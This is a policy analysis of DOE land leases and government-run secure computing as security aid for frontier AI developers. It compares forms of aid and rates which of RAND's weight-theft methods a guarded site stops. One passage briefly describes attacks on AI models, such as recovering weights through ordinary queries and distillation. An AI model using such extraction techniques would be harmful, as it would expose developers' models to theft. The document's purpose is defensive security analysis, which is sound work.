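# Federal sites and government-run secure computing as security aid for AI developers

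## What is to be protected, and the ways a government can help

In-kind security aid is land, buildings, guards or services that a government provides to a company instead of money. Since 2025 the US government has offered Department of Energy (DOE) land to companies that build AI data centers, and it has planned high-security computing for its own military and intelligence agencies. Both can be seen as security aid to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, because both could put AI computers inside or beside places the government already guards. Whether this is a good use of public money depends first on what a thief would try to steal.

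### Model weights, and where the copies sit

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. After training, they are stored as a very large file, and anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model. A thief also needs the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the numbers fill, but may be able to work it out from the weights. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization whose report on securing weights has become the common reference in the field, explained the importance of weights by comparing costs. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a stolen copy would have cost, at 2024 prices, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time have already leaked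 and cannot be recovered.

A foreign state has reasons to steal a model beyond avoiding the cost of training one. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor how customers use them, but a thief can escape both protections. Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, pointed out that access to the weights allows a thief to remove most safeguards. The developer also never sees the thief's queries. A stolen model could also do research. The gravest case in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a model that can replace whole teams of AI researchers. A thief with enough computing power might use such a model to develop far stronger systems quickly.

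Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights, added two worries that people often overlook when they speak of "theft". One is sabotage, which becomes more tempting as rival states catch up, since a spoiled training run might put the leader out of the race for good. The other is the theft of algorithmic secrets, the techniques that make training efficient. Physical barriers can't stop this kind of theft, because the secrets can fit into a couple of lines of code or an engineer's memory.

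Weights are easier to protect because they are large. Frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. If hardware limits the connection to ten megabits per second, the transfer takes more than 18 days, which gives a security team time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether developers could impose such limits without crippling legitimate work.

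Model weights are hard to protect because there is never just one copy. During training, the current weights sit in the memory of the cluster's chips, and the cluster regularly saves snapshots to storage. Researchers then take copies to refine and test the model. The company runs more copies for its own staff, and others for inference (running the finished model for users) in data centers that must stay online around the clock. Some customers run the model on their own premises. RAND treats these as five separate environments that each need protection, and lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways attackers could reach the weights. According to Thiergart, weights were still sometimes on researchers' own hardware and laptops in May 2025.

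### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training, an ordinary cloud provider's data center |
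| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards at the data center, a visitor log, weights on servers only |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Sweeps for intruders and hidden devices, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, a ban on devices near the machines, four layers |
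| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for the most sensitive classified intelligence, eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how high a priority the target is for the attacker. The institutions in the SL4 row can mount their standard operations more than a hundred times a year. The SL5 row covers the handful of operations that a leading state prioritizes most, with a team that tailors its research to one target. To indicate the resources available to states, RAND cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and a statement by the FBI's director implying that China employs more than 175,000 hackers.

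RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach for the time being and expected that any developer attempting it would need help from the national security community, which creates a role for public aid. The experts disagreed sharply at this end of the scale, with some thinking the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker and others thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, money spent on reaching SL5 would at best delay such an operation.

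A developer also can't make up for weak security in one area with strong security in another. RAND describes 38 methods of attack, from bribery to armed break-in, and warns that spending heavily to defend against one category leaves a developer open to the others.

### What developers have said about their own level

Companies rarely disclose which security level they meet. Thiergart noted in 2025 that none of this was public, then estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, a few might have begun on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. As co-leader of a task force on SL5 that brings together AI companies, data center operators and security officials, she was well placed to hear about their security, but her estimate is one person's impression and is now a year and a half old. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts her, states more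 firmly in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5. The task force wants US developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

Google comes closest to using RAND's security levels. For models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and other weapons of mass harm, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. It recommends SL3 once models have substantially sped up AI progress, and SL4 once they can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. These are minimum recommendations for the whole field, and Google ties them to RAND's goals but leaves out RAND's lists of measures. The SL4 recommendation is a weak promise because Google reserves the right to accept less where its security matches what others apply to similar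 models.

Google's reasoning about cyberattack models shows why a government might want to intervene. The company accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but it holds that higher levels of security would probably hinder innovation too much to be worthwhile. That position is defensible for a company, though Google's actual defenses may exceed the minimum. The public would bear much of the harm from a theft, so it might weigh security against innovation differently.

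Anthropic uses its own scale. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it brought in its "ASL-3" standard alongside the model Claude Opus 4, partly to prevent the theft of model weights. In the October 19, 2026 edition of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company hopes to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but declines to guarantee any specific level of protection against future attackers. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, and has just added the physical security of data centers to that list because it is now building its own.

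The same roadmap shows that Anthropic changed its mind about isolation. In the May edition, Anthropic wrote that it might one day be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers, but that after early discussions it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity its staff would lose under extreme security, and it planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. It had not concentrated on matching physical controls, preferring other work, and physical protection is the kind of help that a government with guarded land has most of.

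Anthropic recommends stricter security for the industry than it commits to itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that an earlier version of these recommendations named RAND's SL4 and urged protection against insiders, including the chief executive. He found it odd that a company would call a standard necessary for everyone without committing to meet it.

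OpenAI describes its security measures but does not specify a security level. The measures in its *Frontier Governance Framework* include encryption of the weights, approval by several people for access, and inspections at the sites that host its models. In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company promised tighter separation of sensitive systems and more outside testing. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out in August that its upcoming model Astra would be able to break into well-defended systems unaided, so it strengthened the protection of weights and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of the new controls.

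### Four forms of aid in kind, and cash

Suppose a developer has one training cluster, housed in a building on ordinary commercial land. The cluster includes storage for snapshots of the model, and a few hundred employees have access to some part of the system. A foreign intelligence service wants to steal the model's weights, and the government is willing to pay something to prevent it. The government can give the developer money or help in kind in four ways.

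| Help | Who pays | Who owns | Who guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | The government supplies the site; the developer pays for the building and chips | The government owns the land, the developer the data center | The site's own force may patrol the outer perimeter; the developer guards the building |
| A finished protected building | The government pays for the building, the developer for the chips | The same split | The government guards the building; the developer secures its computers |
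| Computing capacity | The government buys or rents the whole facility, and may charge for its use | The government or its contractor | The government or its contractor, including the networks |
| Security services | The government pays its specialists, the developer everything else | The developer | The developer, with government testing and warnings |
| Cash grant | The government, up to the size of the grant | The developer | The developer |

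Real programs will combine these forms of help, and the details of a contract can change any entry in the table. The rows still differ in how close the government's protection comes to the model weights.

If the government provides only land, its help may end at the site's perimeter. The developer in the example would build a new data center on a federal site under a site lease, a contract that lets a private company build and own a facility there. Spies would find it harder to walk in or to park a van full of antennas nearby, but the developer's software, staff and network connections would be the same as before. Its engineers might not move to the site at all. Thiergart thought it extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert, and if they log in from the city instead, an attacker can try to get in through the same connection.

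The government could provide a finished building that meets the standard of a SCIF, a facility accredited for the most sensitive classified intelligence. It would have controlled entrances and shielding against emanations, the signals that leak from equipment and can reveal data. The developer would still install and run its own chips, so the building would not prevent mistakes such as badly configured servers.

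Providing computing capacity is the form of help that involves the government most deeply. The state, or a contractor like those that run most DOE national laboratories, operates the computers that hold the developer's weights and decides who may log in. The developer gains professional protection at every layer, but also a new set of insiders whom it did not hire and cannot dismiss.

A government can provide security services without moving the cluster. Its specialists might vet employees, sweep the building for listening devices, pass on warnings about a planned operation, or attack the company's defenses as a foreign intelligence service would and report what they found. Thiergart recommended public support for these simulated attacks, with testers from the intelligence community. A company cannot buy some of these services on the market because the knowledge behind them is secret.

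A cash grant would let the developer choose what to spend it on, and the developer knows its own weak points better than any agency does. It could hire guards, replace hardware, or remove stray copies of the weights. But it could also spend the grant on things it had meant to buy anyway. Aid in kind has a similar problem, since a company may accept cheap land or power for commercial reasons and do nothing further about security. Thiergart's remedy was to offer cheaper electricity or relief from building rules only to developers that reached a given security level.

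The choice among the five depends on which removes the most theft risk per public dollar. The figure to compare is (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / *C*, where *p*₀ is the chance that the foreign service gets the weights in a given year without the aid, *p*₁ is the chance with it, and *C* is the cost to the public. Nobody has good values for these chances, but invented ones can illustrate the problem with securing only the training cluster. If the service has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights from the cluster and, independently, a 10 percent chance of stealing them from some other copy, the total risk is 19 percent. Securing the cluster perfectly would lower the total to 10 percent. Modest improvements that halved both risks would lower it to 9.75 percent, which is slightly better at equal cost. The difference would be larger with real spies, because they would put their effort into the other copies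 once they found they couldn't get into the cluster.

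## Leasing Energy Department land to data center developers

The US government has gone further in offering land than any other form of in-kind aid. The first version of the leasing program made security a condition of the lease. President Trump canceled it before DOE had asked for any bids, and its replacement is designed mainly for speed.

### The two executive orders

On January 14, 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden signed the executive order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). He told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to find, if possible, at least three sites each on their departments' land where private companies could build and run frontier AI data centers by the end of 2027. A "frontier" data center was one that could train a model roughly as good as, or better than, the best at the time. The companies would pay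 for everything, including the fair market value of the land, the government's environmental reviews and the eventual removal of the buildings.

Bidders would have to submit a plan of "lab-security measures", including rules on which people and materials could enter, and the departments would weigh those measures in choosing winners. The leases would require tenants to meet technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including the security of model weights. Tenants would also have to report their investors and limit the role of anyone the Secretaries objected to on national security grounds. The AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the federal standards institute NIST, would be able to evaluate models that companies developed or ran at the site.

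The Secretaries had to impose these terms only where they judged that doing so was lawful and served national defense or the public interest. Biden let NIST and other agencies pick the standards, and he set no target comparable to RAND's SL4 or SL5. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, judged the requirements too weak to keep US adversaries from stealing the most important models.

Biden's order called for solicitations by March 31, 2025, and winners by June 30. DOE issued only a request for information, in April. That month it also identified 16 federal sites as possible locations for AI data centers, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026). On July 23, Trump revoked Biden's order and signed his own, which the Federal Register published as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*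 (2025).

Trump's order is short, and most of it concerns permits. It directs DOE and the Interior Department to offer sites and the Commerce Department to organize financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. It has no terms on vetting staff, guarding buildings, screening foreign equipment or protecting weights. The definition of a "qualifying project", which gets faster treatment, mentions national security, but a project can also qualify by committing $500 million in capital or by adding more than 100 megawatts of electrical load. Any large AI data center easily meets those thresholds, so its developer gains nothing under the order by making it more secure.

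Both presidents included military bases. Biden asked the Defense Department for at least three sites, the same minimum as DOE. Trump's order has the Secretary of Defense lease base land competitively, under the general statute on leasing military property, when he thinks it necessary or desirable. The leases must support the department's energy, workforce and mission needs, and they are "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping the military's own people and facilities safe, so the clause covers risks to the base, including any from a tenant, but leaves the tenant to secure its own models. A base commander could still write protective duties into a particular lease.

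### What became of each site

The day after Trump signed the order, DOE chose Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. DOE picked them partly for their existing infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *Energy announces first 4 AI data center sites on federal lands*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the effort "the next Manhattan Project". Each site then ran its own competition for developers.

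| Site | Request for proposals | Deadline | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | September 8, 2025 | November 7, 2025 | No known selection |
| Oak Ridge | September 30, 2025 | December 1, 2025 | Proposals turned down for now |
| Savannah River | September 30, 2025 | December 5, 2025, perhaps extended | Lease talks with Amentum |
| Paducah | November 4, 2025 | January 30, 2026 | Brookfield chosen as developer |

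Sources disagree on some of these dates. For Oak Ridge, a local news report dates the request October 27, but the change log in the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) dates the first version September 30 and a revision October 14. At Savannah River, Salem reported in *RFP for Savannah River data centers closed, proposals being assessed* that the competition closed on December 5, but the Department of Energy's notice *Request for Proposals* (2025) is dated December 22 and gives a deadline of January 9, 2026. NNSA may have reopened the bidding for a few weeks.

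The first big announcement concerned a fifth site, the former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), released on March 20, describes a plan by SB Energy, a company owned by Japan's SoftBank, for a 10-gigawatt data center. SB Energy also plans 10 gigawatts of new power generation. Natural gas would supply 9.2 gigawatts, with $33.3 billion in Japanese funding from a trade and investment deal between Japan and the United States. SB Energy is also investing $4.2 billion in transmission lines with the utility AEP Ohio.

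Officials broke ground at Portsmouth the same day, and by April DOE's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) was describing the project as standing on leased land. The lease paperwork seems to have been unfinished at the groundbreaking. In August a DOE spokesman said the department would concentrate on completing and signing data center leases at Portsmouth and Paducah.

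On July 20, NNSA announced that it had chosen the engineering contractor Amentum for lease negotiations at Savannah River, a 310-square-mile complex that once made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. The proposal pairs a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, first from gas and later from nuclear reactors. NNSA stressed that the selection was not a final award and that any lease would depend on permits, safety and security evaluations, and other federal approvals.

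Paducah followed on July 29, when the Department of Energy (DOE) named the investment firm Brookfield as developer and operator of a 1.8-gigawatt campus there (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). More than $100 billion in private money would fund the whole project. The power company NextEra would build 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. DOE expects construction to end in 2031. In *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, Tamborrino (2026) gave 2032 as the completion date for the full build and put the capacity available for computing at about 1.2 gigawatts.

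DOE had offered only part of the Paducah site, which covers roughly 3,550 acres according to *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The law firm Perkins Coie counted about 785 acres in the solicitation, while DOE slides posted by the National Academies give a maximum of 700. Cleanup of the old plant should last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, so the data center would sit beside an active decontamination project for decades.

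Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (August 2026) that DOE was, for the time being, turning down the proposals it had received for data centers at Oak Ridge so that it could concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky. The department gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

Idaho was the first site to open its competition and had by far the most land. DOE made about 100,000 acres available there, according to *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' account of DOE's briefing for bidders. Perkins Coie put the part meant for rapid deployment at 44,000 acres. DOE expected to announce its selection on December 19, 2025, but almost a year later there is no sign that it has.

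### What a tenant gets and what it pays

A site lease provides little more than land. At Oak Ridge, DOE offered the land "as-is" under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, without utilities or other services unless the tenant negotiates for them. The tenant designs, finances, builds, owns and runs the data center. When the lease ends, the government can either keep the buildings without paying for them or have the tenant tear them down and restore the land, with monitoring that typically lasts more than five years.

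The Idaho terms, described in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025), provide for a development period of 6 to 18 months for permits, design and finance, then one to two years of construction, then an initial operating lease of ten years or more that the parties can renew. Since AI chips have a useful life of around four years, a tenant would replace its computers at least twice during such a lease, and the original security rules might not suit the later machines.

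Rent is mainly cash, though Idaho applicants could propose paying in kind. They could also discuss supplying computing to the government, in which case the data center would be providing aid in kind to the laboratory. At Oak Ridge, DOE also wanted projects that might serve the national laboratory's own high-performance computing needs from as early as October 2028. DOE would judge the proposals on five criteria, including the "return to the government."

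Tenants have to arrange their own power, which is usually their largest problem. According to Hogan Lovells, DOE told developers at the Idaho briefing that it would not give them access to its internal electricity network, its federal water rights or a fiber connection. They would have to get power from a utility or their own plant, buy water rights on the open market, and find a network provider. At Oak Ridge, a tenant could connect to DOE's equipment only with written approval.

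The leases cost the public little. McDonald and colleagues noted that DOE would provide no funding through the Idaho competition and expected projects to fund themselves, though developers could apply separately to DOE's loan office. In the formula for comparing forms of aid, *C* is therefore close to zero, or negative if the rent exceeds the cost of running the program. A lease could be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk of theft only slightly, but whether it reduces the risk at all depends on what the site and the lease add to the tenant's own defenses.

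### Permits and neighbors

Developers may care more about how soon they can build than about the rent. Federal land has a drawback here, because signing a DOE lease is itself a federal action under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study environmental effects before they decide. A data center on private land may need no such study if no federal permit or money is involved. IFP criticized Biden's order for opening federal land without addressing the resulting permitting problems.

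Trump's order tries to shorten the reviews. It tells agencies to use and create more "categorical exclusions", which exempt whole types of project from detailed study. It also tells them to cover ten years of common construction work in one Endangered Species Act consultation, where the Act normally calls for one on each project. A federal permitting council can publish a project's review schedule and push agencies to keep to it. The order presumes that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost doesn't give the government enough control to trigger a NEPA review, but this doesn't remove the review of the lease.

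The time saved will vary even within one site. Oak Ridge offered two areas. For the land beside the laboratory, DOE could choose and direct an environmental contractor at the developer's expense, or let the developer prepare the environmental study itself. For the old K-25 uranium plant, DOE could start from a 2011 assessment that had already cleared a range of industrial uses. DOE could also sign a conditional lease before a review was complete, but the developer generally couldn't disturb the ground until then.

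*Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), says officials wanted federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition to data centers. They have some legal room to do this. DOE told bidders that federal property inside Oak Ridge's city limits was not subject to local zoning, though it promised to coordinate with the municipalities. At K-25, where non-federal land surrounds the property, it expected developers to respect the zoning rules for industrial use.

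Leasing Energy Department land can let a developer avoid a hostile zoning board, but the project still needs approval from the bodies that control power, pollution and historic land. The Kentucky Public Service Commission must approve the agreement to supply power at Paducah. At Oak Ridge, the regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency and Tennessee's environment department would have had to approve construction on land with a history of contamination. The K-25 footprint is part of a national historical park, so the parties to a preservation agreement could have blocked a project there.

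The two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers. Pounds pointed out that these don't apply in the city, which has its own zoning. DOE did not link its retreat to local resistance when it explained the decision.

### Security duties in the Oak Ridge solicitation

The Oak Ridge solicitation gives the most detail on what DOE asked of a tenant. For both areas, DOE wrote, "There are no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions to the Property." The land next to the laboratory is outside its fence, and a state highway runs between the two parcels. Access to some adjoining land and patrol roads is controlled, however. At K-25, the tenant would share internal roads with DOE and neighboring owners, next to a history museum that receives visitors daily.

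The original K-25 building was a mile from end to end, and the preservation agreement was meant to help the public grasp its size. DOE therefore presumed that a data center on the footprint would have to convey the old plant's scale, and wrote that it should "be constructed to draw attention", which few security officers would want.

DOE's objectives for the lease include "secure and scalable infrastructure", but they set no standard for "secure". DOE judges proposals under five headings: the project description, the project plan, the return to the government, the bidder's organization and experience, and the bidder's finances. A good plan might well cover security, but it is not a separate heading, although Biden had listed it among the criteria for choosing winners. The first dozen lease terms deal with matters such as insurance, utilities, termination and restoring the land, and none covers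 the protection of models.

Some of the terms affect who can get near the computers. DOE must approve any transfer or sublease in writing and may refuse for any justifiable reason, but a developer that only rents computing from the tenant might not count as a subtenant. The solicitation also prohibits "entities of concern", sets rules on disclosing foreign connections, and includes a due-diligence review for research, technology and economic security. These provisions screen the company that takes the lease. They would help if a hostile state tried to become the landlord of an American AI developer, a real danger but a rare one compared with hacking or bribing an employee.

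A standard lease clause lets government staff and agents enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. This is normal for a landlord, but it adds to the number of people with access. In a building that holds frontier model weights, the parties would need to agree on escorts and on which rooms visitors may see, because RAND's SL5 calls for supervised access for everyone.

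A tenant might be able to get security services through the site's operator. Hogan Lovells noted that DOE has historically encouraged companies leasing land at the Idaho laboratory to sign separate service contracts with the contractor that runs it. If those services included guards or staff vetting, the leased site could come closer to being a protected facility. The tenant would have to ask for these services and presumably pay for them.

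The later announcements don't suggest that security has become a higher priority. In announcing Paducah, DOE praised the site's transmission capacity, water, fiber and available land, and promised jobs and cheaper electricity, but did not mention protecting AI models. The Portsmouth announcement claims that the project will strengthen national security and says the data center could support national security research, but it doesn't mention protecting models from theft either. These press releases suggest that DOE thinks it is offering land and power, but they are poor evidence of what the contracts contain, and the security evaluations at Savannah River may lead to real obligations.

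### No frontier developer among the named tenants

None of these announcements names Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or any other frontier developer as a tenant. The companies they name build, finance or power data centers. At Savannah River, Amentum's digital infrastructure partner is DC BLOX, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). DC BLOX and Google both belong to a coalition that promotes nuclear energy in South Carolina, but that does not make Google a tenant.

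Portsmouth has the most suggestive connection to an AI developer. SoftBank and OpenAI announced Stargate, a company that planned to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure within four years, so OpenAI would be a natural customer for a SoftBank data center. The partnership alone doesn't show that OpenAI will train or store models in Ohio.

The missing names matter for the comparison with cash grants because a site can't protect frontier weights it doesn't hold. They also complicate the contracts. Brookfield or SB Energy can promise fences, guards and visitor logs, but the weights will belong to a customer whose engineers log in from elsewhere, and a lease that binds only the data center's owner will not apply to them. Biden's order had tried to address this by applying the security standards to all weights that companies kept at the site or handled as part of their work there.

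### Special compute zones

In early 2025, IFP had proposed a stronger version of Biden's bargain. In a "special compute zone", the federal government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants so that companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, the leading AI and computing firms would have to commit to investing in security. The zones could include federal land, retiring coal plants and areas with good geothermal resources. Of the projects announced so far on DOE land, only Portsmouth is big enough to qualify.

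IFP thinks the market leads AI companies to invest too little in security. A stolen model could harm the whole country, but a company that spends enough to keep out China's best hackers may fall behind rivals that don't. IFP also thinks companies lack expertise that only the intelligence agencies have. Since every company wants power quickly, the government can make security a condition of getting it. A company that accepts would get its cluster sooner, so being careful would no longer put it behind its rivals.

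IFP's figures help explain why speed would be a better reward than cheap land or electricity. A data center with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year over four years, and electricity cost only about 5 percent of that. Halving the power bill would save roughly $280 per chip per year. Leaving a finished data center idle for three months while it waits for a connection would waste about $2,800 per chip, as much as ten years of half-price power would save. The H100 is no longer new, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion probably holds for newer chips.

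The plan will work only if the reward is hard to get elsewhere. If a state government or a landowner can offer power just as soon with no conditions, a developer in a hurry will go there, and the federal sites with strict conditions will go unused. IFP itself warned that firms were looking to the Middle East for energy. The government could avoid this by attaching the same conditions to faster permits on both private and federal land, but then it would be regulating the industry more than helping it.

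IFP wanted Trump to issue a new order to fix three faults in Biden's: slow permitting, a requirement to use only clean energy, and weak security terms. Trump's order of July 2025 largely met the first two requests by shortening reviews and making gas turbines and coal equipment eligible for help. But it also revoked Biden's order, which removed the security terms that IFP had wanted him to strengthen, so companies now get faster permits without taking on any obligations in return.

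DOE could still restore some security requirements without a new order. It told Oak Ridge bidders that it could impose any requirement it considered necessary to keep a lease in line with the law and its own policies. At Savannah River, the terms were still under negotiation when NNSA named Amentum. A lease could require every customer that keeps frontier weights at the site to meet a stated security level. That term would be easiest to obtain before the government signs, because DOE will have much less to offer in exchange once a tenant has a ten-year lease and has spent billions on construction.

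## Which attacks a federal site stops and which it does not

Even if a lease named a security level, the tenant would have to supply most of the protection needed to reach it, because a guarded site helps against only some of the ways to steal a model. RAND sorts its 38 methods of attack into nine categories, and the table gives the number of methods in each. The table assumes a better-protected site than the published lease terms promise, with empty land around the building, fences, armed guards, and entry only for people the government has vetted. RAND did not rate sites against these methods, so the entries are inferences from its descriptions of them.

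| Category | What a guarded site changes | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized code (4) | Outsiders can't easily plug in an infected device | Flaws in any software that an attacker can reach over a network |
| Stolen credentials (4) | Fewer strangers near desks and screens | Phishing, leaked passwords, logins from home |
| Flaws in access control (4) | Almost nothing | Forged logins, weak encryption, hidden backdoors |
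| Bypassing the main defenses (3) | Guards can search people for drives on the way out | Badly configured storage, copies kept elsewhere |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Almost nothing | Flaws in AI software, imitation of a model through its answers |
| Access to isolated data or networks (3) | Keeps antennas and microphones at a distance | Infected drives that trusted staff carry in, taps on cables beyond the fence |
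| Physical entry (7) | Delays intruders until armed guards arrive | Laptops and phones in homes, hotels and airports |
| Supply chain (3) | Guards can inspect deliveries and escort repair crews | Chips and code that someone tampered with before delivery |
| Human intelligence (5) | Vetting may catch a planted applicant | Vetted staff who later take bribes or give in to threats |

Twenty of the 38 methods belong to the top five rows, and an attacker can carry out nearly all of those from another continent. This count is only a rough guide to the danger, since spies use some methods daily and others almost never. Spies also combine methods, so if one step of an operation needs a person at the building, guards may stop the whole operation by stopping that person. Guards can't stop an operation carried out entirely over a network.

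### Attacks over a network

A training cluster on federal land still needs network connections. The Department of Energy even listed high-capacity fiber among Oak Ridge's attractions.

Attackers with enough money can buy a "zero-day", a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. RAND gives prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million and cites a median of five years before an outsider discovers the same flaw. Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the maker, so RAND expects China's government to know of most flaws reported from China before a fix exists. Even at a federal site, an attacker with 50 zero-days can get through layers of software defense that would stop an attacker who has only two.

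A stolen password also works wherever the servers are. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, the attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. They recorded the employee's typing to get a password and used it to reach the company's secrets. An attacker could do the same to an engineer who logs in from home to a cluster in Idaho. If the access system itself has a flaw, the attacker may not need a password. The hackers behind the 2020 SolarWinds operation forged Microsoft login tokens, which made them look like legitimate users.

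Sometimes the owner exposes the data by mistake. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential files, including passwords and over 30,000 internal messages, because an access token gave wider permission than its creator intended. Frontier weights took up terabytes at the time, so an exposure of that size could have included a whole model.

Guards offer the least protection against attacks made through the model's public service. Researchers have recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models by sending ordinary queries. An attacker can also train an imitation on a model's answers, a technique called distillation, without access to the original file. RAND's experts agreed that nobody knows how well such attacks will work against future models.

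### Attacks that need someone nearby

Guards help most against physical entry. RAND describes a Chicago data center where thieves overpowered the guard and took servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. An armed force with reinforcements nearby would probably have deterred them. Checks on visitors would also have helped the Sumitomo Mitsui bank in London, where attackers posing as night janitors attached devices to computers to record typing. One unescorted visit can be enough for an attacker, because a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer costs $180.

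Distance helps protect against eavesdropping on the signals that computers emit. Researchers have extracted decryption keys from outside a room with about $3,000 of equipment. Many experts doubt that anyone could steal a full set of weights this way, because the signals carry too little data. But a key is short, and it may unlock the weights for a thief who has copied the encrypted file by other means.

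The sites differ greatly in how far a building can be from the site's edge. The larger parcel beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory covers about 73 acres. If it were square, its center would be about 890 feet from the nearest edge. RAND cites Soviet laser microphones that could pick up conversations from 1,600 feet in 1947. A windowless data hall would be a poor target for a laser microphone, but offices on the same campus might not be. In Idaho, DOE has set aside 44,000 acres for rapid development. If that land were square, its center would be more than four miles from the nearest edge, though any one tenant would probably get only part of it.

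Cutting a network off from the internet closes many routes into it, but not all. RAND cites a count of 17 malware toolkits that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years, and all 17 had suspected links to states. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be isolated had about 300 unintended communications a year. At a guarded site, an employee with a valid badge might unknowingly carry an infected drive past the guards.

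RAND's experts agreed fairly closely on how feasible the common digital attacks are, but much less on physical entry, emanations, attacks through suppliers and human spies. A guarded site helps mostly against the attacks they disagreed about, so estimates of its value should have wide margins of error.

### Suppliers and employees

The Stuxnet malware reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the site was guarded and its computers were isolated. According to a Yahoo News account that RAND cites, the attackers set up front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device, and they also attacked five suppliers. They aimed to wreck machinery, which is easier than stealing terabytes of data. But Natanz is similar enough to the planned American sites to concern anyone who worries about sabotage of a training run.

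The Department of Energy's (DOE's) draft lease clauses for Oak Ridge cover suppliers in more detail than fences. A tenant would have to give DOE advance notice of certain equipment changes, including new internet-connected equipment from a "foreign country of concern", equipment with source code written in such a country, and any supplier from one that keeps physical or remote access after delivery. The tenant would also have to report new directors, debts to such countries and some foreign investments. DOE could demand changes or end the lease.

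These clauses could expose an obvious foreign foothold. They would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, in which the attackers hid their code in an American company's product. They also would not expose a careless domestic contractor. Thieves stole data on 110 million customers of the retailer Target after getting in through the company that serviced its heating and cooling. AI data centers depend heavily on cooling, and a technician who has passed every background check may still use an insecure remote connection.

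Vetting has limits with employees too. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen spied inside the FBI. RAND adds that recruiters can lie about whom they work for. An employee who thinks AI is moving too fast might help someone who claims to want to slow it down, and never learn that the person worked for a foreign state. Vetting also can't protect weights from people who never visit the site but can log in remotely.

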